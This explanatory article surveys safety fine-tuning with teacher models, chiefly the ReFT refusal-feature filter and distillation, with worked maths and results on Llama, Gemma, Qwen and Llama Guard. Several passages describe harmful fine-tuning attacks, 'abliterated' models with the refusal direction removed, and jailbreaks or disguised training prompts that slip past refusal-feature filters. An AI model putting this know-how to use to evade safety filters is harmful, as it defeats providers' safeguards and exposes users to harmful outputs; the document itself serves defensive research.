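# Off-the-shelf aligned models and safety classifiers as teachers for safety fine-tuning

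## What a safety teacher is and what it can do

A safety teacher is an AI model that guides the training of another model, the student, so that the student learns to refuse harmful requests. Meta, Google and Alibaba publish models that already decline to explain how to make a bomb, and anyone can download classifiers that detect such requests. The open question is whether these models can teach as released or whether developers need to train a dedicated teacher first.

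A *base model* is a language model that has only been pretrained, which means it has learned to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across a large body of text. It has not been trained to follow instructions or to refuse them. Further training on example conversations and human preferences turns it into an *aligned model*, such as Meta's Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Here, "aligned" means only that the model usually follows instructions and refuses harmful ones. In *Refusal-Feature-guided Teacher for Safe Finetuning via Data Filtering and Alignment Distillation*, Ham, Choi and colleagues (2025) tested both kinds of model on harmful prompts. The base Llama-3-8B gave harmful answers 74.6% of the time, and the Instruct version did so 18.7% of the time.

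A *guard model* is a classifier, usually built from a language model, that labels prompts or responses as safe or unsafe. *Llama Guard* (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023) introduced the first of Meta's series of guard models, a Llama 2 model fine-tuned on roughly 10,500 hand-labelled exchanges. The model outputs "safe" or "unsafe", and if the content is unsafe, it also lists the categories of harm.

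A safety teacher can be *ready-made*, meaning an aligned model or guard model used as released, or *prepared*, meaning a model given extra training for the role. Ham and colleagues built a prepared teacher, ReFT, on the assumption that no aligned model was available. In an appendix, they acknowledged that many aligned models exist in practice and tried several in place of ReFT.

### Why borrow safety from another model

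The simplest way to reuse an aligned model's safety training is to download the model and fine-tune it. This isn't an option when the model that needs safety training has a different size or design from any suitable aligned one. Even when it is an option, fine-tuning tends to make the aligned model less safe.

Most experiments on the problem assume fine-tuning as a service, in which a customer uploads examples of a task and the provider trains a model on them. Some examples may be harmful, such as a request for a computer virus paired with an answer that complies. *Antibody* (2026), a paper on defending such services, allows for customers who include harmful data by accident as well as on purpose. The provider doesn't know which examples are harmful. *Surgery* (2026), another defence paper, places the whole responsibility for safety on the provider because it hosts the finished model.

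OpenAI closed its self-serve fine-tuning to new organisations in May 2026 and will stop accepting new jobs from existing customers on 6 January 2027. Google Cloud still offers fine-tuning, and its *Supervised and distillation fine-tuning for open models* lists Llama 3.1 8B in both base and Instruct form, so customers can start from either.

Providers usually align a model before fine-tuning it on customer data. In the version that Ham and colleagues tested, the provider trains a base model on 5,000 harmful prompts paired with refusals and 5,000 harmless prompts paired with helpful answers. It then fine-tunes the model on 1,000 customer examples, by default school maths problems from the GSM8K dataset. When the customer data was clean, 2.2% of the final model's answers to harmful test prompts were harmful. This rose to 16.2% when 10% of the customer data was harmful, and to 71.3% when 50%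 was.

Their alternative fine-tunes the base model directly, without a separate alignment stage, and uses a frozen teacher during fine-tuning. The teacher removes customer examples that it classes as harmful and supplies refusals for the student to imitate on a separate set of alignment examples. This reduced harmful answers to 1.0% when 10% of the data was harmful, and to 0.9% when 50% was. Accuracy on the maths problems also rose, from 39.9% to 49.0% in the 10% case.

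The teacher made the model safer, but the gain in maths accuracy seems to come from merging the two stages. Ham and colleagues also ran the procedure without a teacher, mixing ordinary refusal examples into the base model's fine-tuning and leaving the customer data unfiltered. Accuracy was already 48.7%, but 14.0% of answers were harmful.

### Four jobs for a teacher

A teacher can write example answers, supply next-token probabilities, sort training data or score outputs. Song and Zheng (2026), in *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models*, distinguish supplying an answer, judging a response and predicting a distribution, and point out that each exposes different information. A written answer is a single example. A judgement covers only the response the student gave. A distribution also rates every token the student could have chosen but didn't. When the teacher sorts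 training data, the student may never receive any of the teacher's output and just trains on a dataset with less harmful content.

| Job | What it contributes | Aligned model | Guard model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write example answers | Text to imitate | Yes | No |
| Supply next-token probabilities | A rating of every possible next token | Yes, given access to the probabilities | Only for the words of a verdict |
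| Sort training data | Fewer harmful examples | Yes | Yes |
| Score outputs | A verdict on each finished answer | Yes, if prompted to judge | Yes |

Having the teacher write answers requires the least from its owner, who only has to provide text. Google Cloud sells this as a product, in which a large Chinese model, GLM 5.2, writes answers and a smaller Qwen or Gemma model trains on them. Google recommends it for maths and other step-by-step reasoning, and doesn't list safety among its uses. If the student learns from the teacher's probabilities instead, the trainer needs those as well as the text. The calculation is simplest when teacher and student divide text into the same tokens, which is usually true within a *model family* (models from one developer that share a design and a tokenizer) but often isn't across families.

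A trainer can use an aligned model to sort data by asking it to judge each example, or by comparing its activations on a new prompt with its *refusal feature*, the average difference between its activations on harmful and harmless prompts. ReFT uses the second method.

Guard models can do less as teachers because they write verdicts instead of replies. Inan and colleagues read a graded safety score from the probability of a guard's first output token. That score is useful for sorting and scoring text, but it doesn't show how to begin a polite refusal or answer a harmless medical question. Anyone who uses a guard as the only teacher must therefore get refusals from another source, such as a public dataset.

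### Distillation

Training a student to imitate a teacher's answers or its probabilities is called *distillation*. The term comes from *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, 2015), which aimed to compress large networks into small ones. The probabilities a network gives to wrong answers carry information. A classifier of handwritten digits may be sure that an image shows a 2 and still give "3" a thousand times the probability of "7", which shows that this 2 looks more like a 3 than a 7. In the paper's test on a standard digit set, a large network made 67 errors and a small one made 146. The small network made only 74 when it also learned to match the large one's probabilities.

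A language model gives every token in its vocabulary a raw score, or logit, $z_i$. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

$T$ is the temperature, normally 1. A higher temperature flattens the distribution, so that unlikely tokens count for more. The student's distribution $q$ comes from its own logits in the same way, and training reduces the gap between the two, which the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures:

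$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \parallel q) = \sum_i p_i \log \frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

The divergence is zero when the distributions match. Raising the temperature shrinks the training signal by a factor of about $T^2$, so Hinton and colleagues multiply the loss by $T^2$ to keep its weight steady relative to any other loss term.

Suppose the prompt is a harmful request and the vocabulary has only three tokens: "Sorry", "I" (as in "I can't help with that") and "Sure". The teacher's logits are 4, 3 and 0. A hard label keeps only the top choice, while a soft label keeps the whole distribution. At temperature 1, training on either label pushes each student logit in proportion to the target probability minus the student's current probability.

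| Next token | Hard label | Soft label | Student now | Push from hard label | Push from soft label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Sorry" | 1 | 0.72 | 0.30 | +0.70 | +0.42 |
| "I" | 0 | 0.27 | 0.10 | −0.10 | +0.17 |
| "Sure" | 0 | 0.01 | 0.60 | −0.60 | −0.59 |

Both labels push "Sure" down by about the same amount, but the hard label also pushes down "I", although it opens a good refusal, while the soft label raises it. The KL divergence here is 0.84 (with natural logarithms). At temperature 2 the soft label would be 0.57, 0.35 and 0.08, which gives "Sure" six times its previous weight. Softer labels can make the student less safe. When Ham and colleagues raised the temperature from 1 to 5 and kept the weight of the distillation loss at 0.1, harmful answers rose from 0.5% to 12.8%. They suggest this happened because the student no longer followed the teacher closely.

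Either the teacher or the student can write the text that the two models are predicting. In *off-policy* training, the teacher writes the answers and the student learns to continue them. In *on-policy* training, the student writes the answers and the teacher assesses them, often token by token. A good teacher would never begin an answer with "Sure, first you", so off-policy examples don't show a student that has done so how to recover. On-policy training queries the teacher at that point. Song and Zheng caution, however, that a capable teacher can become unreliable when it has to continue from a mistake it didn't make. On-policy work also often reverses the KL divergence, putting the student's distribution first, which heavily penalises the student for favouring tokens to which the teacher assigns low probability. In the three-token example, the reversed divergence is 1.93, nearly all of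 it due to "Sure".

### How researchers measure the result

The *harmful score* is the percentage of test answers that a judge model labels harmful. Ham and colleagues use the classifier Beaver-Dam-7B to judge 1,000 answers to prompts from BeaverTails, a public safety dataset. The *attack success rate* is the percentage of harmful requests in a benchmark that the model complies with. Lower is better for both, but scores from different tests can't be compared directly. In *Can Native Safety Travel?*, Shang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a small safety-trained model on maths problems and measured an average attack success rate of 14.16% across four benchmarks. The rate for the same recipe was 38.40% on BeaverTails prompts with a different judge.

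These judges are classifiers, much like the guard models that can serve as teachers, so evaluation also risks being circular. A student trained on one classifier's scores may have learned to score well on that classifier in particular, so a different judge gives better evidence of its safety.

A model that refuses everything gets a perfect harmful score, so researchers also need to measure *over-refusal*, the refusal of harmless requests. The most telling test prompts sound dangerous but aren't, such as a question about how to kill a process on a computer. *Task accuracy*, the share of correct answers on the customer's task or a general benchmark, captures only part of over-refusal, because a model can solve every maths problem and still refuse the question about the computer.

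For a teacher that sorts data, *recall* is the share of harmful examples that it catches, and a *false positive* is a harmless example that it flags. *Precision* is the share of flagged examples that really are harmful. F1 combines precision and recall in one number between 0 and 1:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

Results for ReFT show why recall alone is not enough. With 10% harmful data mixed into maths problems, Ham and colleagues found that ReFT flagged every harmful example and 2.3% of the harmless ones, for an F1 of about 0.91. When the harmless data came from AlpacaEval, a set of general instructions, recall was still 99.9%, but ReFT flagged 23% of the harmless examples. In a batch of 1,000, it would discard about 207 good examples to remove 100 bad ones, and F1 drops to about 0.49. A provider worried mainly about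 safety might accept that loss, but the customer who supplied the data might not.

### Two senses of transfer

Safety can transfer from teacher to student in two ways, and a student can show one with hardly any of the other. In immediate transfer, the student refuses right after training with the teacher. In lasting transfer, it still refuses after someone fine-tunes it again without the teacher.

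Shang and colleagues tested both kinds of teacher on several students trained from SmolLM2-1.7B, a small base model. They measured each student's average attack success rate before and after fine-tuning it for one pass through GSM8K, a dataset of harmless maths problems. The rate rose from 1.78% to 15.82% for a student whose teacher had received ordinary safety training after pretraining. It rose from 0.31% to 15.47% for a student that learned off-policy from SafeLM-1.7B, whose developers had worked safety into the pretraining data. For a model with conventional safety training and no teacher, it rose from 2.58% to 14.16%. Both students therefore looked slightly safer than the model without a teacher before the GSM8K fine-tuning, and slightly less safe afterwards.

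Transfer can last, at least in part. A student that learned on-policy from SafeLM rose only from 0.16% to 5.16%. Ham and colleagues measured harmful scores at the end of fine-tuning that the teacher supervised, so those scores are evidence of immediate transfer.

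## How a teacher is prepared

The KAIST teacher starts as a copy of the student's base model. Ham and colleagues simultaneously train the copy to refuse harmful requests and to separate harmful from harmless prompts in its internal activations. They called the teacher ReFT in 2025 and Ref-Teacher in the 2026 rewrite of the paper. This training replaces the usual alignment stage and uses the same 10,000 examples. A provider therefore trains and freezes one teacher per base model and can use it for every customer's fine-tuning job.

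### Why the student starts from base weights

With 10% harmful customer data, a student that started out aligned finished with a harmful score of 16.2 and 39.9% accuracy on maths problems. The 2026 version compares this with a base model trained without a teacher on the same customer data plus safety examples. That model did better on both measures, with a harmful score of 2.0 and 47.9% accuracy.

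The comparison changes two things at once, because the aligned model saw no safety examples during fine-tuning. Ham and colleagues ran another experiment that helps separate them. They applied ReFT's filtering and distillation to models that were already aligned, including three whose alignment stage used a published defence against harmful fine-tuning (RepNoise, Vaccine or Booster). The table compares those results with the results of starting from the base model, as reported in the same 2025 version.

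| Starting weights | Harmful score without ReFT | With ReFT | Maths accuracy without ReFT | With ReFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base, safety examples mixed in | 14.0 | 0.5 | 48.7 | 49.0 |
| Aligned, standard method | 16.7 | 1.1 | 40.6 | 42.1 |
| Aligned with RepNoise | 30.4 | 1.4 | 38.4 | 39.2 |
| Aligned with Vaccine | 4.8 | 2.2 | 24.4 | 22.0 |
| Aligned with Booster | 5.9 | 1.9 | 43.4 | 43.8 |

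(The 16.7 and the earlier 16.2 come from the same recipe. The lower figure is an average over three random seeds.)

With the teacher, every student ends up at 2.2 or below, so the starting weights have little effect on safety. They affect accuracy much more, with the student that starts from base weights reaching 49.0% and the best one that starts from aligned weights about five points lower, with or without the teacher. All the rival defences in the paper start from aligned weights, which probably explains much of ReFT's lead over them on maths.

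Mixing safety examples into the customer's data has a drawback, and the 2026 version uses it to argue for a teacher. Each training step combines two gradients, one for the loss on the customer's data and one for the loss on the safety data. The gradients conflict when they point in partly opposite directions, so that their dot product is negative. For a small step of size $\eta$ along their sum, the customer loss changes by roughly

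$$\Delta L_{\text{user}} \approx -\eta\left(\lVert g_{\text{user}}\rVert^2 + g_{\text{user}}\cdot g_{\text{safe}}\right)$$

If $g_{\text{user}} = (1, 0)$ and $g_{\text{safe}} = (-0.6, 0.8)$, their dot product is −0.6, so the step reduces the customer loss by $0.4\eta$, compared with $\eta$ for the customer gradient alone. If the safety gradient were twice as long, the customer loss would rise by $0.2\eta$.

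Filtering removes harmful customer examples, which train the model to comply with the kind of request that the safety examples teach it to refuse. The teacher's soft labels are meant to reduce the conflict that remains between the customer data and the safety data. Ham and colleagues argue that soft labels make the safety loss smoother and so easier to combine with the customer's loss.

### The refusal feature

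ReFT's filter uses the refusal feature, which the KAIST team took from a 2024 paper by Andy Arditi and colleagues, *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*. Each layer of a model produces a vector of activations for each token in a prompt, and the feature is a direction in the space of those vectors. When Arditi's team removed that direction from an aligned model's activations, the model stopped refusing, and when they added it, the model refused harmless requests.

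In the KAIST notation, $f^l(x)$ is the activation at layer $l$ for the last input token of prompt $x$. If $\mu^l_{\text{harmful}}$ and $\mu^l_{\text{harmless}}$ are the averages of these activations over a set of harmful prompts and a set of harmless ones, the refusal feature is

$$R^l = \mu^l_{\text{harmful}} - \mu^l_{\text{harmless}}$$

The filter scores a new prompt by the cosine similarity between the prompt's activation and $R^l$. The cosine is 1 when two vectors point the same way, 0 when they are perpendicular and −1 when they are opposite.

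An activation in an 8-billion-parameter model has thousands of dimensions, but two are enough to show the calculation. Suppose two harmful prompts have activations (3, 4) and (5, 4), and two harmless ones have (0, 4) and (2, 4). The averages are (4, 4) and (1, 4), so the refusal feature is their difference, (3, 0).

| Prompt | Activation | Cosine with refusal feature | Target in teacher training | Distance from target |
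|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful A | (3, 4) | 0.60 | 1 | 0.40 |
| Harmful B | (5, 4) | 0.78 | 1 | 0.22 |
| Harmless A | (0, 4) | 0.00 | −1 | 1.00 |
| Harmless B | (2, 4) | 0.45 | −1 | 1.45 |

A threshold of 0.5 separates the two groups, but a threshold of 0 would also flag Harmless B. Zero is not a special value here because all four activations share a large second component. Subtracting the averages cancels that component in the feature, but the component still affects each activation's length and therefore the cosine.

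Ham and colleagues measured the percentage of prompts that fell on the correct side of each model's threshold, before and after preparation. They used 500 harmful prompts from BeaverTails and 500 harmless ones from Alpaca, a set of general instructions.

| Model family | Base | Aligned | Prepared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 82.4 | 94.4 | 99.8 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 74.5 | 80.4 | 99.7 |
| Qwen2 7B | 93.2 | 95.2 | 99.7 |

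Preparation nearly eliminates errors in all three model families, and Gemma improves the most. The test somewhat favours ReFT because ReFT's training prompts came from the same two datasets as the test prompts, though from different examples.

### Training the teacher

The training loss has an ordinary part and a new part. The ordinary part, $\mathcal{L}_{\text{align}}$, is the cross-entropy loss of standard alignment on the usual refusals and helpful answers. The new part is a penalty, or regularisation term, that pushes the cosines in the worked example towards their targets. With $c(x)$ for the cosine between $f^l(x)$ and $R^l$, the whole loss is

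$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{teacher}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{align}} + \lambda\Big(\underset{\text{harmful } x}{\operatorname{mean}}\,[1-c(x)] + \underset{\text{harmless } x}{\operatorname{mean}}\,[1+c(x)]\Big)$$

The terms in square brackets are the distances from target in the worked example, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. Ham and colleagues warn that too strong a penalty can make the teacher's responses incomprehensible. The worked example shows why, since Harmful A reaches a cosine of 1 only if its second component vanishes relative to the first. That component represents everything else a real model's layer records about the prompt, which later layers need to write an answer.

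An aligned model would supply a refusal feature at the start, but the method assumes that none is available, so the algorithm builds the feature as it trains:

1. Draw a batch of harmful and harmless prompts, and add them to two running collections.
2. When the collections reach a set size $C$, compute $R^l$ from them and empty them.
3. Until the first $R^l$ exists, set $\lambda$ to 0, which leaves ordinary alignment training.
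4. Compute the loss and update the teacher's LoRA weights, which are small matrices added to the frozen base model.

At the end, the algorithm returns the trained weights and the latest $R^l$.

The feature needs recomputing because training moves the activations that define it. An earlier method, from *Robust LLM Safeguarding via Refusal Feature Adversarial Training* (Yu, Do and colleagues, 2025), recomputed it every four training steps from 32 harmful and 32 harmless prompts. *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* (Llorente-Saguer, 2026) shows how far a direction can move by comparing base and instruction-tuned versions of small models. The direction that separates harmful from harmless prompts turned by 17° to 39° between the two versions in three model families, and by 73° in Gemma 3. In the tuned Gemma, the base model's direction caught only 17.5%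 of harmful prompts at a 1% false-positive rate, while the tuned model's own direction caught 75.1%.

*HARC* (Chua, Wu et al., 2026) uses a gentler penalty to fine-tune already aligned models to resist jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's refusals. The penalty on harmful prompts stops once the cosine reaches a set margin, and harmless prompts are penalised only if their cosine rises above zero. A KL term keeps the model close to its original behaviour on harmless prompts. *HARC* also blends each newly computed direction with the old one, whereas the KAIST algorithm replaces the old one. Average attack success fell by a factor of 4.67 on Llama-3.1-8B, and over-refusal didn't rise. This suggests that a model can become much safer without pushing the cosines all the way to 1 and −1, although a jailbreak test doesn't measure how well a model filters data.

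### Guiding the student

The frozen teacher first filters the customer's data. It gives example $i$ a weight $\omega_i$ of 0 if the cosine between its prompt and the refusal feature exceeds a threshold $\tau$, and a weight of 1 otherwise. The student's loss is then

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{student}} = \underset{\text{customer examples } i}{\operatorname{mean}}\,[\omega_i\,\ell_i] + \alpha T^2\,\underset{\text{safety examples}}{\operatorname{mean}}\,[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_t \parallel p_s)]$$

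The left-hand term trains the student on the customer examples that pass the filter, using the cross-entropy loss $\ell$. The right-hand term is the distillation loss, which pulls the student's token probabilities $p_s$ towards the teacher's, $p_t$, at temperature $T$ and with weight $\alpha$. It uses as many safety examples as there are customer examples. These come from the data that trained the teacher, so the teacher has already learned the right responses to them.

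The filter checks only the prompt, so it would keep a harmless question with a dangerous answer and discard a harmful request that the customer had paired with a good refusal. Neither case arises in the KAIST experiments, where every harmful prompt comes with a harmful answer.

Within that setting, the method also worked for two other model families. Ham and colleagues prepared a separate teacher for each, again with 10% harmful data. Compared with standard alignment and fine-tuning, the method cut the harmful score from 26.4 to 1.3 for Gemma2-9B and from 37.9 to 0.6 for Qwen2-7B, and raised maths accuracy by about three to four points in both. Larger uploads didn't weaken the protection. With 2,500 customer examples, Llama's harmful score was 63.9 after standard fine-tuning and 1.0 with the ReFT method. When the whole upload was harmful, the ReFT score was 1.3, presumably because the filter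 removed nearly all of the upload and left the student to learn from the safety examples.

### How much the preparation settings matter

Ham and colleagues varied the update interval $C$, the regularisation strength $\lambda$ and the threshold $\tau$, and found only small differences in the student's results. The harmful score in the default set-up averaged 1.0 over three seeds with a spread of 0.5, so differences of a few tenths of a point could easily be noise, and the ranking of the settings means little. Raising the distillation temperature from 1 to 5 had a far larger effect, pushing the harmful score above 12.

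The filter discards a prompt when its cosine is above $\tau$, so lowering $\tau$ discards more data. The paper's written explanation of the threshold results wrongly implies the opposite for low thresholds, so anyone adjusting the filter should follow the formula. A lower threshold catches more harmful prompts but also removes more of the customer's good examples.

The threshold probably matters so little because preparation pushes the two groups of prompts far apart. In a test of ReFT, the best threshold was −0.92 when harmful prompts were mixed with film-review sentences, −0.99 with news articles and 0.965 with maths problems. Accuracy was at least 99.5% in every case.

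An aligned model used as released leaves less room for error in setting the threshold. On the same three mixtures, the best thresholds for Llama-3-8B-Instruct all fell between 0.01 and 0.095. With them, the model sorted 94.8% to 99.9% of prompts correctly, but they were chosen using the correct labels. A provider doesn't know which customer prompts are harmful, so it would need to set the threshold on other data, and that threshold might not work as well on the customer's prompts.

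### Filtering does most of the work

To see what each part contributes, Ham and colleagues removed filtering, distillation or both. Without distillation, the student still trained on the safety examples, but with ordinary hard labels. These are the 2025 results:

| Filtering | Distillation | Harmful score | Maths accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 14.0 | 48.7 |
| No | Yes | 8.9 | 46.6 |
| Yes | No | 0.7 | 47.3 |
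| Yes | Yes | 0.5 | 49.0 |

Filtering alone removes 13.3 of the 14 points, leaving a score of 0.7. Distillation alone removes about five points. Using both lowers the score to 0.5, but with 1,000 test answers that means five harmful answers instead of seven, a difference too small to show that adding distillation helps.

It is unclear whether filtering improves accuracy, as the paper claims. With distillation, accuracy rose from 46.6% to 49.0% when filtering was added, but without distillation it fell from 48.7% to 47.3%. The test had 872 maths problems, so the standard error on each score is about 1.7 points, and none of the differences between these scores is clearly real.

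Filtering also accounts for most of the effect in the 2026 version, but there the row with neither component has a harmful score of 2.0 and a maths accuracy of 47.9%. Both versions describe this row as a base model trained on unfiltered customer data and hard-labelled safety examples, yet the model in one version gives seven times as many harmful answers as the model in the other.

The discrepancy affects whether it is worth preparing a teacher. If the true figure is 14.0%, the teacher prevents about 135 harmful answers in every 1,000. If it is 2.0%, no teacher could prevent more than 20, and a provider could get most of the benefit by mixing refusals into the customer's data. But the 2.0% figure applies only to uploads that are 10% harmful. A teacher could still help much more when half the upload is harmful, because it would filter out a larger number of examples that would otherwise weaken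 the effect of the refusals.

### Does the feature detect harm or refusal?

Ham and colleagues interpret the refusal feature as capturing only what is relevant to refusal, and then use it to detect harm. Refusal and harm would coincide in a model that refused every harmful prompt and no harmless ones, but real aligned models answer some harmful prompts and refuse some harmless ones. If the feature tracks refusal, a filter built on it will keep those harmful prompts and remove those harmless ones.

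*LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) provides the strongest evidence that models represent these two concepts separately. The researchers read activations at the last token of the user's request and the last token of the whole input. These tokens differ because the chat template adds a few special tokens after the request.

Zhao and colleagues found that a model's hidden states for harmful prompts clustered together at the end of the request, whether or not the model went on to refuse them. At the end of the chat template, theclusters depended on whether the model refused, so harmful prompts that it accepted were grouped with harmless ones that it accepted. ReFT reads the last input token, which is at this second position when a chat template is used.

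They then tested whether the two directions have different effects. They gave models harmless requests followed by a question about whether the request could cause harm, to be answered "Certainly" or "No". Pushing the activations along the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly". Pushing them along the refusal direction generally left it at "No". The harmfulness result is convincing because the answer changed as predicted. The refusal result is weaker because a push towards refusal might produce "No" whether or not the model classifies the request as harmful.

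The results from the KAIST team's own base models are also hard to explain if the refusal feature detects only refusal. The base Llama complied with most harmful requests, yet its refusal feature classified 82.4% of prompts correctly, and the base Qwen's classified 93.2%. Those models had little or no refusal behaviour to detect. Llorente-Saguer found the same pattern in 12 models of up to 1.3 billion parameters, a third of which were "abliterated", meaning that the refusal direction had been removed from their weights. Measured by AUROC, the chance that a random harmful prompt scores higher than a random harmless one, base models did nearly as well as instruction-tuned ones, and abliterated models came within 0.003 of the tuned models they were made from.

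So the activations contain information about harm as well as refusal, and the direction one finds depends on which tokens one reads them from. Llorente-Saguer compared a direction computed over all the prompt's tokens with one computed at the last token, as in Arditi's method, and found them about 73° apart. Each detected harm with an average AUROC of about 0.99 on the kind of activations it was fitted to, so it may hardly matter which one a filter uses on plainly worded prompts.

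The choice of layer also matters. Chua and colleagues found that in Llama-3.1-8B the harmfulness and refusal directions are most similar around layer 12 and diverge in the late layers. The KAIST team takes its feature from layer 12 of Llama3-8B, a closely related model, so the feature probably mixes harmfulness and refusal. This is better for a filter than a late-layer feature, which would depend more on whether the teacher is going to refuse.

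Preparation reduces the problem further. The penalty in ReFT's loss uses the dataset's labels, so it pushes a harmful prompt's score towards 1 even if the teacher would still answer that prompt. By the end of training, the refusal feature is closer to a trained harm classifier than to a record of the teacher's refusals, whereas a ready-made teacher has not been corrected in this way.

A trained classifier can pick up the wrong cue, however. Llorente-Saguer points out that the harmful prompts in AdvBench, a common test set, all end in a full stop, while almost none of the harmless prompts in a cleaned copy of Alpaca do. A classifier given only the final punctuation would separate them with an AUROC above 0.99. The KAIST team used BeaverTails instead of AdvBench, but it too trained on harmful prompts from one collection and harmless prompts from another. ReFT may have partly learned the difference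 in style between the two collections. That would help to explain why it flagged 23% of the harmless AlpacaEval instructions, though some of those may resemble harmful requests. ReFT's good results on maths problems, reviews and news don't rule this out, because none of those read much like the BeaverTails prompts.

Disguised prompts are a more serious worry. Yu and colleagues found that four kinds of jailbreak all shift a model's activations away from the refusal feature, and that restoring the feature made the attacks much less successful. A customer could disguise harmful training prompts in the same way to get them past the filter. Ham and colleagues acknowledge that an attack aimed at the refusal feature could defeat their method.

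Yu and colleagues propose a defence that works in nearly the opposite way to ReFT. They remove the refusal feature from the activations during part of training and still teach the model to refuse, so that it learns to rely on other evidence. After this training, deleting the feature from Llama-3-8B-Instruct produced harmful answers 10.4% of the time, down from 53.3%. ReFT concentrates the evidence in one direction, which makes its filter very clean on ordinary prompts but possibly fragile on disguised ones.

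Reading the harmfulness direction might be safer than reading the refusal direction, because Zhao and colleagues found that some jailbreaks suppress the refusal signal but leave the harmfulness signal largely intact. Their detector, Latent Guard, uses a model's activations at the end of the request. On Qwen2, it correctly classified 75% of harmful prompts disguised as persuasion, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3. On undisguised prompts, however, Llorente-Saguer measured a lower AUROC for Latent Guard (0.959) than for Llama Guard 3 (0.994).

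The internal signal that a request is harmful also barely changed when Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned models to accept harmful requests. *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* (2026) starts from the same distinction between recognising harm and refusing, and tries to preserve the link between the two when code-writing models are fine-tuned.

A teacher that only sorts data may need much less preparation than one that also supplies refusals. An abliterated model could in principle make a good filter, but a student that imitated its answers would learn to comply with harmful requests.

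## Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Llama Guard in the prepared teacher's place

In an appendix to the 2025 version of their paper, Ham and colleagues replaced ReFT with four ready-made teachers to sort the customer's data and supply soft refusals. Three were aligned models (Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Google's Gemma-2-9B-it and Alibaba's Qwen2-7B-Instruct) and one was a guard model, Llama Guard 3. The customer's task was again GSM8K maths.

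None of the four models matched ReFT as a teacher. After fine-tuning, the base Llama-3-8B had a harmful score of 7.4 with Llama Guard 3 as the teacher, compared with 0.5 with ReFT. Maths accuracy was nearly the same in both cases.

Each aligned model taught a copy of itself rather than a base model. A frozen Llama-3-8B-Instruct guided the fine-tuning of another Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and likewise for Gemma and Qwen. The table shows each aligned model's harmful score as released and after this self-teaching. The last column shows the scores of base models that learned from a prepared teacher of their own family.

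| Model family | Aligned model as released | Aligned model after teaching itself | Base model with prepared teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 18.7 | 13.9 | 0.5 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 5.9 | 4.9 | 1.3 |
| Qwen2 7B | 22.8 | 20.6 | 0.6 |

Each score is based on 1,000 test answers. If the before and after scores are independent samples, the standard error of the change is about 1.6 points for Llama, 1.0 for Gemma and 1.8 for Qwen, so only Llama's drop of 4.8 points is clearly more than chance. Gemma's maths accuracy also fell, and a possible one-point gain in safety does not seem worth that loss.

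### How many harmful records get past each teacher

Ham and colleagues blame imperfect classification. An off-the-shelf aligned model separates harmful from harmless prompts less cleanly than ReFT does, so more harmful examples reach the student.

Suppose a customer uploads 1,000 records, of which 100 are harmful. On BeaverTails and Alpaca prompts, Llama-3-8B-Instruct's refusal feature classified 94.4% correctly. If that rate applied equally to harmful and harmless records, the filter would miss 5.6% of the 100 harmful ones, or about 6, and discard 5.6% of the 900 harmless ones, or about 50. The same calculation for the other teachers gives:

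| Teacher | Accuracy (%) | Harmful records that survive | Harmless records lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 94.4 | 6 | 50 |
| Gemma-2-9B-it | 80.4 | 20 | 176 |
| Qwen2-7B-Instruct | 95.2 | 5 | 43 |
| Prepared Llama | 99.8 | 0 | 2 |
| Prepared Gemma or Qwen | 99.7 | 0 | 3 |

These figures probably overstate the problem for the actual experiment, because maths problems are easier to tell from harmful requests than Alpaca's general instructions are. For maths, the paper gives separate rates for harmful and harmless prompts, though only for Llama. The Instruct model caught 98.2% of the harmful prompts and kept 99.6% of the maths problems, so it would miss about 2 harmful records and remove 4 harmless ones. ReFT, at 99.8% and 99.2%, would miss almost no harmful records and remove 7 harmless ones. The base Llama would miss only 4 harmful records.

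Two surviving records seem unlikely to account for a harmful score of 13.9, because in the same version of the paper, a base student trained on ordinary refusals scored 14.0 with all 100 harmful records left in.

These rates hold only at the best possible threshold, which was 0.035 for Llama-3-8B-Instruct on maths. Ham and colleagues set ReFT's threshold at 0.9 and don't give one for the aligned models. If they used 0.9 for every teacher, the aligned models' filters probably removed almost nothing, since few prompts are likely to have a cosine similarity that high without ReFT's extra training. The weak results would then come from a badly set filter and have little to do with classification accuracy.

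### Better classifiers were not clearly better teachers

Something other than classification accuracy seems to limit these models as teachers. Qwen2-7B-Instruct is the most accurate classifier of the three aligned models, but its harmful score fell by only about 10% of its starting value, compared with 17% for Gemma and 26% for Llama.

The results fit the explanation better when measured in percentage points. Llama improved by 4.8 points, Qwen by 2.2 and Gemma by 1.0, the same order as their ranking on catching harmful prompts, rather than overall accuracy. However, Gemma started at 5.9, so it could not drop by many points. Three models would also land in any given order by chance one time in six, and the difference between Llama's drop and Qwen's is about the size of its standard error.

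The 2025 paper also reports the accuracies twice for the same models, with different figures each time, so Qwen's 0.8-point lead over Llama is weak evidence of a real difference.

The models' starting safety scores predict their final scores better than their performance as classifiers does. Gemma was the safest model both before and after the experiment, although its filter was by far the worst. Llama came second both times and Qwen third.

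### Fine-tuning the same models without a teacher

The released models' scores before any fine-tuning are a poor baseline, because a provider has to fine-tune the model on the customer's data anyway. A better baseline is the same fine-tuning without a teacher. Ham and colleagues didn't run that control for the aligned models, but two other papers report something close to it.

*Jailbreak to Protect* (Ham, Jang et al., 2026), a later paper from the same KAIST group, fine-tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-2-9B-it on GSM8K with 10% harmful data and used the same judge. *AsFT* (Yang, Zhang et al., 2025) covered all three families, also with 10% harmful data, but the customer's task was sorting news articles and the harmful examples came from a different dataset.

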